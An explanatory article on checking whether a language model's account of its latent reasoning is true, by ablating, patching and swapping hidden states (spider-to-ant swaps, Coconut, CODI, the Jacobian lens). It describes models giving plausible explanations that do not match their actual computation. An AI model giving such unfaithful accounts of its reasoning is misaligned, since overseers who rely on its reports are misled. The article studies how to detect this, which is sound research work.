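# Checking a Model's Account of Its Latent Reasoning by Intervening on Hidden States

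## What is latent reasoning, and why is a model's account of it hard to check?

Latent reasoning is reasoning that a language model does without writing it out. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces its output one small piece at a time. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain-of-thought. But a model can also go through intermediate steps in the numbers it computes between receiving a question and replying. If a user then asks how it reached the answer, the model will give an explanation in ordinary language, its report, which will usually sound sensible but may not be true. Researchers have started to test such reports by changing some of the numbers partway through the computation and observing how this affects the answer and the report.

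The problem appears even in simple addition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Asked for a one-word answer, the model correctly gave 95. Asked to explain briefly how it got there, it described the school method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

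The researchers, at Anthropic, could compare this explanation with a trace of the model's computation. They had trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from components ("features") that people can label more easily than the model's own neurons, and used it to trace how features influenced one another and the answer. The trace showed two parallel calculations. One was a rough estimate, in which features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits. A feature that works like a single entry in a memorised addition table responded to "ends in 6, plus ends in 9" and promoted answers ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the rough estimate settles the tens digit, as carrying does on paper. The team found the same features active when they traced the conversational version of the question,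 which had drawn the schoolbook explanation.

A trace through a substitute model is only a hypothesis about the original, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the original model. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the last-digit calculation collapsed but the rough estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the wrong ones digit. Reversing the low-precision features disrupted the estimate and left the last digit unchanged. The feature for the table entry "6 plus 9" was also active when the model was predicting the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. When they exchanged that entry for "9 plus 9", the predicted year moved from 1995 to 1998, as expected. The answer of 98 in the original sum is explained by the model adding the remaining digit, 9, to itself, but the same logic predicts 92 when the final 9 is suppressed,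 and the model answered 91.

These interventions are good evidence that the two calculations exist and drive the answer. They are weaker evidence that no carrying took place, because the method misses a lot. The researchers estimate that it gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures a small fraction of what the model does. The model could in principle be using the schoolbook method in the computation they missed, though there is no positive sign of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model, released in October 2024, and newer ones may well add differently or describe their adding better. The case matters here because it contains all the parts of the problem and is small enough to follow by hand.

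### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. At each token's position it keeps a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96). *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the list as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the bottom of the stack, the list encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the top, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and uses those scores to choose the next token.

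This running list is usually called the residual stream. The picture goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes each layer as adding its result to the list instead of replacing it. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the starting numbers and everything earlier layers added. A hidden state is the list at one layer and one position. A 20-token prompt in a 50-layer model yields about a thousand hidden states in a single pass, and each may be hundreds or tens of thousands of numbers long.

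Each layer has two parts. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately, and attention moves information from the hidden states of earlier positions into those of later ones. An explanation that a model writes after its answer can therefore draw on the hidden states behind that answer only if attention carries information from them to the later positions.

Two further observations from Elhage and colleagues explain why researchers intervene as they do. First, no individual number in the list has a fixed meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. So researchers who want to find a concept such as "Texas" in a hidden state look for a direction, a particular mixture of all the numbers, and alter the state along it. Second, whatever a layer adds stays in the list until a later layer removes it, whether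 or not anything uses it.

### Silent steps within a pass, and latent thoughts between passes

An ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, can take several reasoning steps in a single pass through its layers. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". Their trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" promoted "Austin", so the model was not just recalling a memorised sentence. The trace also showed a more direct shortcut to the answer. To test the middle step, the team suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a stranger route in Llama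 3.1 8B, a small open model. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 back to February.

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can follow one another before it has to emit a token. Writing the steps out gets around this limit, because each token goes back in as input and the computation passes through all the layers again. But the intermediate results then have to be passed on as tokens, which can hold far less information than hidden states. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts one token at about 15 bits and one hidden state of 2,560 numbers at about 40,960 bits. Those are capacities, and nobody has shown that a model fills the larger one, but the difference explains the appeal of repeating the computation without turning each step into words.

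A latent-reasoning model does this. It runs the question through its layers, takes the final hidden state at the last position, and feeds that state back in as though it were the next token. Then it repeats the procedure a set number of times before it starts to write. In the notation of Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, lightly simplified:

$$h_t = F\big(E(x),\, e_1, \dots, e_t\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

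Here $E(x)$ is the question in numerical form, $F$ is the whole transformer, and "last" selects the final position. The state $h_t$ is a latent thought, and $g$ is any processing applied to it before it becomes the next input $e_{t+1}$. Both standard designs fit this formula, but they are trained very differently and also differ slightly in $g$.

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", omits $g$ and feeds the state back in unchanged. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) start from a model that has learned to write its steps. In the first stage of further training, they replace the first written step with one or more latent thoughts. In the second stage they replace the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remain. At every stage they score the model only on the remaining text. They note that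 this objective rewards latent thoughts for helping to predict what comes afterwards, in whatever way works, rather than for compressing the words they replaced.

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) puts a small two-layer network in the place of $g$ and trains the model in a single stage. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher learns to write out the steps and then the answer, while the student gets only the question and produces six latent thoughts before answering. A penalty pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at every layer, but only at the colon in "The answer is:". Written steps shift the hidden state at that colon, and the penalty is meant to make the student produce the same shift without them. On GSM8k, a standard set of grade-school word problems, the small model GPT-2 got 43.7% right when trained this way, against 44.1% when trained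 to write its steps and 19.1% when trained to answer directly. Without the penalty, *CODI*'s score fell to 24.5%.

Other designs loop over their layers without adding positions to the sequence. The model in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), for example, sends its hidden states through the same layers up to 16 times in training. To intervene on such a model, researchers have to choose which pass through the layers to change, whereas with Coconut they choose which latent thought to change.

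Neither Coconut nor CODI specifies during training what each latent thought must contain. The third thought need not hold the third reasoning step, or any step at all. Even a researcher who built the model from scratch therefore has no known correct answer against which to check the model's report.

### Where the report comes from

The model may have reconstructed its carrying explanation for 36 + 59, working back from the question and the answer to a plausible path between them without using the states that produced the answer. The numbers 36, 59 and 95 were already in the text when it wrote the explanation, and its training data must contain many similar explanations of sums. A model could write the same explanation for a sum done by a pocket calculator. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between explanation and computation to training. A model learns to explain by imitating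 explanations, but it learns to add through whatever adjustments to its internal connections improve its predictions, so the two need not agree. More generally, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model's explanation of a decision is often plausible yet may bear no relation to the computation behind it.

Reconstruction is harder to catch because it can produce a correct account. Suppose a model completes the Dallas sentence and then reports that it first identified Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Going by the California swap, that report would be correct. But anyone who knew the geography would give the same account, and so would a model whose description had no connection to its Texas features. The report's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it came from those features.

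Some reports may be more than reconstructions, because attention gives later positions access to the earlier states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that models keep a small set of representations they can report on and reason with, amid a much larger volume of processing that they can't. If that is roughly right, the reliability of a report should depend on what it is about. My guess is that a model has a fair chance of reporting "Texas" from its internal states and very little chance of reporting a lookup table for last digits, but this would need to be tested on the case at hand.

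### Reading a step out is not enough

If a model's report can't be trusted, an alternative is to read its hidden states directly. At first sight, this works surprisingly well for latent thoughts. Shen and colleagues applied to CODI's latent thoughts the same matrix that turns a final hidden state into token scores. They then checked, on problems the model had answered correctly, how often the right intermediate result was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The figure was 97.1% for problems with one intermediate result, 83.9% for those with two, and 75.0% for those with three. They concluded that the method makes the model's reasoning transparent.

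Aswal and colleagues trained a control model on Coconut's schedule but used fixed, learned filler tokens as its "thoughts", so no hidden state was fed back as input. On arithmetic problems, the numbers read from the control's thought positions matched true intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did. Yet the control solved only 26.4% of the problems, against 41.8% for CODI. Correct intermediate results can therefore be readable without any feedback of hidden states, and more of them doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. This means the readout alone can't settle whether CODI uses its latent thoughts. The comparison doesn't show that CODI ignores them, and how much such models depend on their latent thoughts varies by task.

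A step is decodable if an outside tool can read it from the hidden state. It is causally used if altering it changes what the model does in the way the step's content predicts. A step can be decodable without being used because information stays in the residual stream until something removes it, so a number can remain readable in a hidden state even if no later layer uses it. The tool may also be doing some of the computation itself, by finding a pattern that the model never uses. Conversely, a state can matter a great deal to the model but look like noise to a tool that expects a different format. The test for causal use requires a predicted change because almost any large enough change to a hidden state will alter the output somehow. Replacing Texas with California was informative because someone could have predicted the new answer, Sacramento, in advance.

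Anyone who has a model can save every hidden state from a run, so in one sense the record of its reasoning is complete. But nobody has a translation of those numbers into the kind of steps found in a model's account of its reasoning. Comparing that account with a decoded readout therefore only compares one unconfirmed interpretation with another. An intervention at least has an outcome that needs no interpreting, since the model either outputs "Sacramento" or it doesn't. How much can such outcomes establish about a model's account, and what can researchers test when no record of the true steps exists?

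## What should change when a hidden state is altered, if the model's account is true?

Suppose a model completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and then reports that it first worked out that the animal was a spider. We can't check this directly, but if it is true, interfering with "spider" partway through the computation should have some effects and not others. For instance, replacing it with "ant" should change the answer to 6, as it did for a Claude model in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

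### The causal diagram

Call the question Q, the latent step S, the answer A and the report R. The model's account describes the chain Q → S → A, in which the question leads to "spider" and "spider" leads to 8. There may also be a direct route Q → A that skips the step, such as a memorised link between webs and the number 8. When the model comes to explain itself, three things can influence what it writes:

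$$Q \to R, \qquad A \to R, \qquad S \to R$$

The model can always read the question and the answer in the text, but the latent step can affect the report only through attention. A reconstructed report depends only on the question and the answer.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) models explanation this way, with a decision $Y = f(X, U_Y)$ and an explanation $Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)$. Here $X$ is the prompt, and the two $U$ terms cover everything else that affects each output, such as the training data and the randomness of sampling. The explanation depends on the prompt and the decision, and any influence from a latent step would have to be part of $U_Z$. This setup is reasonable for a method that only edits prompts and reads outputs, but it can't distinguish a report that draws on the latent step from a good guess.

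For latent-reasoning models, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, give each step its own variable. Leaving out the random terms, they write

$$H_t = f_t(H_{<t},\, x), \qquad Y = g(H_{1:T},\, x)$$

where $H_t$ is a latent thought, x is the question and T is the number of thoughts. An intervention, which they write as $\mathrm{do}(h_t \leftarrow \tilde h_t)$, overwrites one thought and recomputes everything after it. The x inside g is important because it allows the answer to come straight from the question, whatever the latent thoughts contain.

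As the Dallas example showed, an account can be true without coming from the states it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, treats accuracy and grounding as separate requirements. A grounded description depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have produced a different description. For accuracy, we can use the definition in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which calls an explanation faithful if the role it gives a state is the role that state plays in producing the output. In the spider case, whether the account is true depends on the arrow S → A, and whether the model got it from the state depends on S → R. One intervention on S can test both if researchers record the answer and the report.

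### What a true account predicts

If the model reached 8 by way of "spider", then removing "spider" from its hidden states should make 8 less likely. This prediction is the easiest to test but also the weakest, because any damage can make a correct answer less likely. Li, Bai and colleagues measure the effect of removal by the flip rate, the share of problems on which the final answer changes, including from wrong to right. A high flip rate shows that a state affects the answer, but not what the state contains.

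Substitution is a more demanding test. If "ant" replaces "spider", the answer should become 6, and a change to 7 or "many" should count against the account, or at least not for it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, call this criterion flip-to-target. They gave small Qwen3 models a list of facts about made-up words and had them follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each step. For each step, they made a second version of the facts in which that step had a different result, and worked out the new final answer. They then copied the hidden states at the written step from a run on the second version into a run on the original. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, against 11.3% when they put the same states at a random position. They counted a change to any other answer separately, as disruption.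 Because the steps were written, the result doesn't show that silent steps work the same way, but the scoring rule applies equally well to both.

An equally large change to something the account doesn't mention should have little effect. Testing this takes a matched control, an intervention of the same kind, place and size that carries nothing about the concept. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026), which also studies written reasoning, uses what it calls a placebo: it patches the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning and averages over several draws. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, counts only the excess over such a control as evidence:

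$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

$I_C$ is the intervention on the concept, $I_0$ is the control, and Δ is the measured effect. A random direction is the simplest control, but scrambled-label controls and checks on edit size can expose problems that it misses. Researchers also have to consider what the account takes for granted. For example, "I worked out that it was a spider" doesn't mention that the question was about legs, so it wouldn't count against the account if altering the "legs" concept changed the answer, as it would.

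The last prediction concerns the report. If researchers make the swap and then ask the model how it reached its answer, a grounded report should name the ant. The timing of the swap matters. Lindsey describes asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model may reply "I am thinking about love" merely because it had to finish the sentence somehow. Researchers can avoid this by altering only the positions up to the answer, not those where the model writes its report. "Ant" can then reach the report only through attention to the altered states or through the answer.

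### Testing for omissions

An account could pass all of these tests and still leave out much of what happened. If "spider" and a memorised link from webs to 8 both contribute, the swap may still succeed, and the report will have told half the story. To look for omissions, researchers can keep the named step and scramble the rest:

$$\mathcal{M}\big(x;\; h_{\text{named}} \leftarrow h_{\text{named}}(x),\;\; h_{\text{rest}} \leftarrow h_{\text{rest}}(x')\big)$$

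The named part keeps its value from the original question x, and everything else takes its value from a run on another question x′. Let x′ be about the number of legs on the animal that barks, so that only the animal differs from x. If the account is complete, the model should still answer 8. If it answers 4, something outside the named part carried information about the animal.

Aswal and colleagues did something close to this with latent thoughts. They ran a model on a partner problem with a different answer, then put the original problem's latent thoughts back at one layer and left the other positions as they were. They scored the recovery as

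$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{patched}}}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where KL measures how far the model's output probabilities are from those of the original run. A score of 1 means full recovery, 0 means none, and a negative score means that the patch made things worse. On grade-school arithmetic, restoring all the latent thoughts together gave the best recovery of any site they tried, for both Coconut and CODI. On a puzzle about following links through a graph, it recovered nothing, while restoring the prompt positions worked well. An account of the graph puzzle that described only the latent thoughts would therefore have left out whatever settled the answer. The test is coarser than the omission test in the formula, because it restores entire states and not just the part of them that a report names.

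A failed omission test is harder to interpret than a passed one, since scrambling most of a model's states may break the model. One safeguard is to repeat the procedure with an x′ that describes a spider in other words, so that the right answer is still 8. If the model fails there too, the scrambling caused the failure, and the result is not evidence for or against the account.

### The operations

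To ablate a whole hidden state, researchers overwrite it with zeros, $h \leftarrow 0$, or with its average over many prompts, $h \leftarrow \mu$. Zero looks like the natural way to delete something. But as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, it is an arbitrary value to the model, with no reason to be neutral. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) works out how far from neutral it can be. Take one component of the model, with one value on a given prompt and another on a partner prompt that has a different answer. Let m be the midpoint between the two values and Δ the partner's value minus the prompt's own. Setting the component to z then amounts to a dose of

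$$\lambda(z) = \frac{2(m - z)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was, −1 gives it the partner's value, and 0 sets it midway between the two. With invented values of 6 on the prompt and 4 on the partner, m is 5 and Δ is −2, so zeroing the component gives a dose of −5 and moves it three times as far as a full exchange would. If the two values are swapped, zeroing gives a dose of +5, which enlarges the difference it was supposed to remove.

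The choice of edit matters more for some research questions than for others. Li, Bai and colleagues compared zeros, two kinds of average and three kinds of added noise on CODI. The weaker edits changed fewer answers, but the relative importance of the latent steps stayed about the same. They used zeros in their main experiments because zeros need no tuning, but conceded that such a strong edit may push the model into states it would never normally reach.

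Directional ablation removes only one concept's share of a state. If $\hat v$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, then

$$h \leftarrow h - (\hat v^{\top} h)\,\hat v$$

The term in brackets measures how much of h lies along the direction, and the formula subtracts that amount. For example, if a state has two numbers, (3, 4), and the concept lies along the first axis, the result is (0, 4). *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026), which credits the method to Arditi and colleagues, applies it at every position and layer so that the model can't easily rebuild the concept later. Zero can cause the same problem as before on a smaller scale, because it may be an unusual value for the spider direction. Setting the amount to its average over many prompts avoids this.

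Patching takes a state from another run. In the notation of Li, Guo and colleagues,

$$h_{\ell,t}(x) \leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x')$$

for layer ℓ and position t. The donated state is one that the model really produced, which is the attraction of the method, but it brings along everything else that differs between the two prompts. Researchers therefore use pairs that differ in as little as possible. They can also patch along a single direction, $h \leftarrow h + \hat v\hat v^{\top}(h' - h)$, where h′ is the donor state. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced this variant under the name directional activation patching.

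Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$. It can introduce "ant" but doesn't take "spider" away, so the model may end up with both. A swap deals with the two together. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers put the source and target directions side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$, read off how much of each the state contains, and exchange the two amounts:

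$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here σ swaps the two entries of c, and $V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of V, corrects for the two directions not being at right angles. A state with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" becomes one with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Everything outside those two directions stays the same. The swap has an advantage over steering because it uses the amounts already in the state, so nobody has to choose a strength.

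A clamp holds part of a state at its value from the unaltered run, $c_{\text{clean}}$, while the researchers alter something else:

$$h \leftarrow h + V\big(c_{\text{clean}} - V^{+}h\big)$$

In the diagram, this blocks a route. Suppose steering towards "eight-legged" changes the answer, and the researchers repeat the steering with the "spider" share clamped. Any effect that remains can't have gone through that share.

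### Turning a phrase into a direction

These formulas take a direction as input, but the model's report is only a phrase. An ideal phrase names one value from a family of alternatives with known consequences, as in "I worked out that it was a spider." "I carried the 1" describes an operation, and testing it would mean finding where the model holds the carried digit. "I weighed the possibilities carefully" names no value that one could swap for another, so it gives no specific prediction to test.

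The commonest way to find the direction is a difference of means. The researchers record hidden states on prompts that involve the concept, average them, and subtract the average over comparable prompts that don't:

$$v_{\text{spider}} = \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{spider}) - \operatorname{mean}(h \mid \text{other animals})$$

The direction's meaning depends on the prompts used to find it. If every spider prompt mentions webs and asks about legs, the direction will mix "spider" with "webs", "legs" and possibly "8", and a swap along it might change the answer by inserting the new number directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* guards against this in one experiment by using prompts that imply the same unspoken concept through different clues and ask different questions about it. In other experiments, a simple request to talk about the concept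 was enough, with the average over 100 other concepts subtracted.

A second method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the concept is present, and use its weights as the direction. Like other readouts, a probe may pick up something that the model never uses. The Jacobian lens, from the same work as the swap formula, estimates how a small change to a hidden state would affect the model's tendency to produce each word in the vocabulary, now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. Because this defines each word's direction by its effect on what the model says, the direction is well suited to comparison with the model's report. But the basic lens covers only concepts that fit into one token, and its direction for "spider" might not be the one the model uses in calculations about spiders.

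All these methods can return a direction that doesn't match the phrase. The researchers should check on new prompts that the direction's share rises when the concept is relevant and stays low for closely related concepts such as "scorpion". If the direction fails that check, a failed swap isn't evidence for or against the model's report.

### Choosing the site, the layer and the strength

A swap in the wrong place can make a step look unused. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) used pairs of short sequential problems that shared their last input but had different intermediate results and so different answers. It replaced the states at one latent position with those from the partner problem. The answer flipped to the partner's in 90.1% of cases when the swap was at the marker that opens the latent phase, 80.1% at the first latent thought, 71.5% at the second, and 0.5% at the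 fifth. The model had already used the intermediate result by then, so a test of the fifth thought alone would have wrongly suggested that the model never used it.

Depth matters in a similar way. In the Claude models studied in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, usable concepts appear in the lens from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the layers. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found their effect in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-4B, and it was gone by layer 20 of 36. These ranges overlap only partly, so researchers shouldn't assume that the best layer in one model will also be the best in another.

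Trying every site and reporting the best can produce false positives. With 20 positions and 30 layers there are 600 sites, and if a useless patch appears to work 1% of the time, about six will appear to work even if all of them are useless. Eftekharizadeh's rule is to choose the site by what it represents, using separate development examples, and to fix it before looking at the outcome of any intervention. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses a more lenient approach in one of its tests. It lets outcomes guide the choice, but selects the sites on some cases and evaluates them on others, along with matched controls. Both approaches are defensible, but the first is more likely to miss a real effect, and its results are easier to interpret.

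Researchers can search over steering strengths in the same way. Eftekharizadeh forbids them to keep raising the strength until the text changes. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) sets the strength in advance at 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the length of the original hidden-state vector. For ablation, it uses a control that changes the hidden state by the same relative amount, though it notes that changes of equal size can have different effects downstream.

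### Could the model have guessed the new step?

Suppose the model answers 6 in the swapped run, and someone then asks which animal it had in mind. The reply "ant" would not show that the model has access to its altered states, because a model that knows some biology could infer an insect from the 6 on the page and guess "ant". If it guesses this way, the swap reaches the report through S → A → R in the diagram, but the researchers wanted to test S → R. Lindsey's requirement of internality rules out this route because the state's influence on the description must not pass through the model's own written output.

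The most direct remedy is to hold the answer text fixed. The researchers make the swap but write 8 into the transcript as the model's answer, then ask for the explanation. A report of "ant" now can't have come from the answer, which points to a spider. They can also do the reverse, leaving the hidden states alone and writing in 6. If the model now says "ant", reading the answer was enough to produce that report. The two runs separate the effect of the state from the effect of the text. Eftekharizadeh holds the answer fixed in this way and then reads the explanation. The drawback is that the written answer conflicts with the model's own states. If the model says "spider" after the swap, the written 8 may have prevented it from reporting "ant" when it otherwise could have.

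Another option is to ask for the report without having the model write an answer first. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to say how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. The explanation prompt contained the question, so they could patch the same place in the question text in two separate runs and measure the effect on the answer in one and on the explanation in the other. Across patching sites, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in a version whose training didn't keep its answers close to the original model's. This is good evidence that the answer and the explanation draw on states at the same places, but weaker evidence that they draw on the same content, because some places in a prompt matter for almost any output.

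Researchers can also measure how guessable the intermediate step is by giving a second model the question and the new answer and asking it to name the step. The first model's report has to be more accurate than these guesses. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) showed the need for such a baseline in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, which re-examined experiments where models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own hidden states. In one experiment, the labels recorded whether a fact the model had learned or a contradictory claim in the prompt was dominant inside the model. Gemma 3 27B predicted one set of these labels with 48% accuracy, but a simple classifier that saw only the initial encodings of two names from the problem reached 57%. The model's success therefore didn't demonstrate access to its hidden states. An unaltered copy of the model under test is a sensible choice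 of guesser, because a weak one would be too easy to outperform.

Choosing substitutes that share an answer also helps. Ants, beetles and bees all have six legs, so the model can't infer from the answer 6 which of them the researchers put in. If it names the right insect much more often than the guesser does, the information must have come from something other than the number.

### A worked example

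The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers collect 100 questions like the one about the spider, all of which a model answers correctly while reporting the expected intermediate step. They swap that step for another of the same kind and do not intervene while the model writes its report. They count an outcome as following the swap only if it matches the value they had predicted.

| | Report names the new step | Report does not |
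|---|---|---|
| **Answer becomes the predicted one** | 55 | 15 |
| **Answer does not** | 7 | 23 |

A matched control edit, of the same size but in a random direction, moves the answer to the predicted value in 8 cases. The answer follows the real swap in 55 + 15 = 70 cases, an excess of 62 percentage points. Even with an uncertainty of about nine points either way on the 70, the named steps clearly drive many of these answers. The researchers can't tell which individual cases would have moved anyway. They also have no control figure for the model's report, and would need one before drawing the same conclusion about it.

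In the 55 cases where both follow, the model's original account was probably true, and the new report has changed as a grounded report should. But in these cases the model could also have worked back from the new answer. Suppose the researchers repeat all 100 swaps with the original answer written in, and the report names the new step in 31 cases, down from 62 when the model wrote its own answer. Those 31 reports can't have depended on the new answer, since it never appeared. The other 31 may have depended on it, or the conflicting text may have suppressed some grounded reports. We can't tell which from these figures alone.

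In the 15 cases where only the answer follows the swap, the model's original account was probably true, since changing the named step changed the answer as predicted. But after the swap, the model didn't name the new step. If it still said "spider" while answering 6, it most likely took "spider" from the question's mention of webs, and its first report may have been right for the same reason. Such reports would mislead anyone who relied on them when the model's actual step differed from the obvious one.

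In 7 cases, the report followed the swap but the answer didn't. The model seems to have described a state that it could read but that didn't determine its answer. It couldn't have inferred the new step from its written answer, so these reports are some of the better evidence for grounding, though their explanation of the answer looks false. A backup pathway could also explain the mismatch by restoring the original answer after the swap. With only 7 cases, a few lucky guesses would account for much of the count.

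The 23 cases where neither follows are the least informative. The model may not have used the step, or the swap may have failed because the direction was poor, the layer was wrong or the edit was too weak. To help distinguish these explanations, the researchers could apply the same swap to a question where it is known to work. If it works there but not here, that is some evidence against the original account. Otherwise the right verdict is Eftekharizadeh's "not established", which applies only to this intervention at this site and leaves open whether the model used the step in some other form.

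## Can altering one hidden concept change both the answer and the report?

The spider-to-ant swap comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. The researchers looked for hidden states that a model can put into words, then tested whether the model also reasons with them. If it does, a single edit should change both the answer and the model's description of how it got there. Their results make this likely for some kinds of reasoning, although most of the experiments measured only one of the two. They also found tasks where an edit changes what the model says about a text without affecting what the model does with the text.

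### How the Jacobian lens finds a direction for a word

To build the Jacobian lens, the researchers run a text through the model and pick a layer ℓ and a position t. They calculate how a tiny change to the hidden state there would alter the final-layer state at the same position and at every later one. The result is a Jacobian, a square table of numbers. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final state for each unit of change in the j-th number of the hidden state. They average these tables over positions and over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each:

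$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Averaging over texts removes much of what is specific to any one of them. In a question about legs, a nudge towards "spider" also pushes the model towards "8", but in most other texts it doesn't. The general tendency to say "spider", now or later, remains after averaging.

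To read a hidden state, the researchers multiply it by the averaged table and apply the model's own last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm rescales the result, $W_U$ turns it into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Without $J_\ell$, this is the older logit lens method, which is essentially how Shen and colleagues read intermediate results from CODI's latent thoughts. The logit lens works well in the last layers but returns mostly noise in earlier ones, because they encode concepts in different coordinates.

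The product $W_U J_\ell$ has one row per token, and that row is the token's direction at layer ℓ. An invented example with two-number states shows why (it leaves out the rescaling):

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w_{\text{spider}} = (1,\; 2)$$

Multiplying h by J gives (2, 1.8), so the score for "spider" is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1.8 = 5.6. Multiplying $w_{\text{spider}}$ by J first gives (0.9, 2), and its dot product with h is the same score, 0.9 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 5.6. So (0.9, 2) is the direction for "spider" at this layer, and moving the hidden state along it makes the model more likely to output the word.

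The team compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens and with the tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. The tuned lens predicted that output so well that, on two-step questions, it tended to show the answer and miss the intermediate step. The Jacobian lens recovered more of the known, unspoken steps than either other lens on all six sets of test prompts. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's directions also disturbed the output about twice as much as removing those of the other lenses.

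### The J-space

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has numbers. With that many directions to combine, one could build almost any hidden state out of words, so it would mean little to say that a state is made of them. The researchers therefore allow only a few words at a time, and only in positive amounts:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} a_i v_i + r, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

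The $v_i$ are token directions, S is the small set of them in use, and r is the remainder. The J-space is the set of all states that such a sum can produce with no remainder. The limit k is usually 25 or less, because about 25 directions are active above chance at a typical position. The same numbers in a hidden state carry both the sum and the remainder, so the J-space isn't a separate part of the network.

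In the layers where the readouts make sense, the sum accounts for at most 10% of the variance in hidden states, which is roughly their squared length after subtracting the average. Much of the rest seems to track routine details, such as the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

### Changing what the model says it picked

In the simplest test of reporting, the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When the team swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every position, the model named rugby instead. They repeated this across fourteen categories, using new items that hadn't been among the model's ten most likely answers. The swap put the new item in the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

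This result shows less than it seems to, because the lens defines the "Rugby" direction by its tendency to make the model output "Rugby", and the swap covered the position where the model was about to name its sport. A failure would have been surprising. The researchers acknowledge that some link between the lens and the model's output follows from how they built the lens.

They then made a second vector for each item from a difference of means, without using the lens. They split each vector into a J-space part, made of up to 16 token directions, and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. They repeated the swaps with every edit scaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. Even that 5% seems to have depended on the J-space, because it fell to zero when they clamped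 the relevant token directions at their original values.

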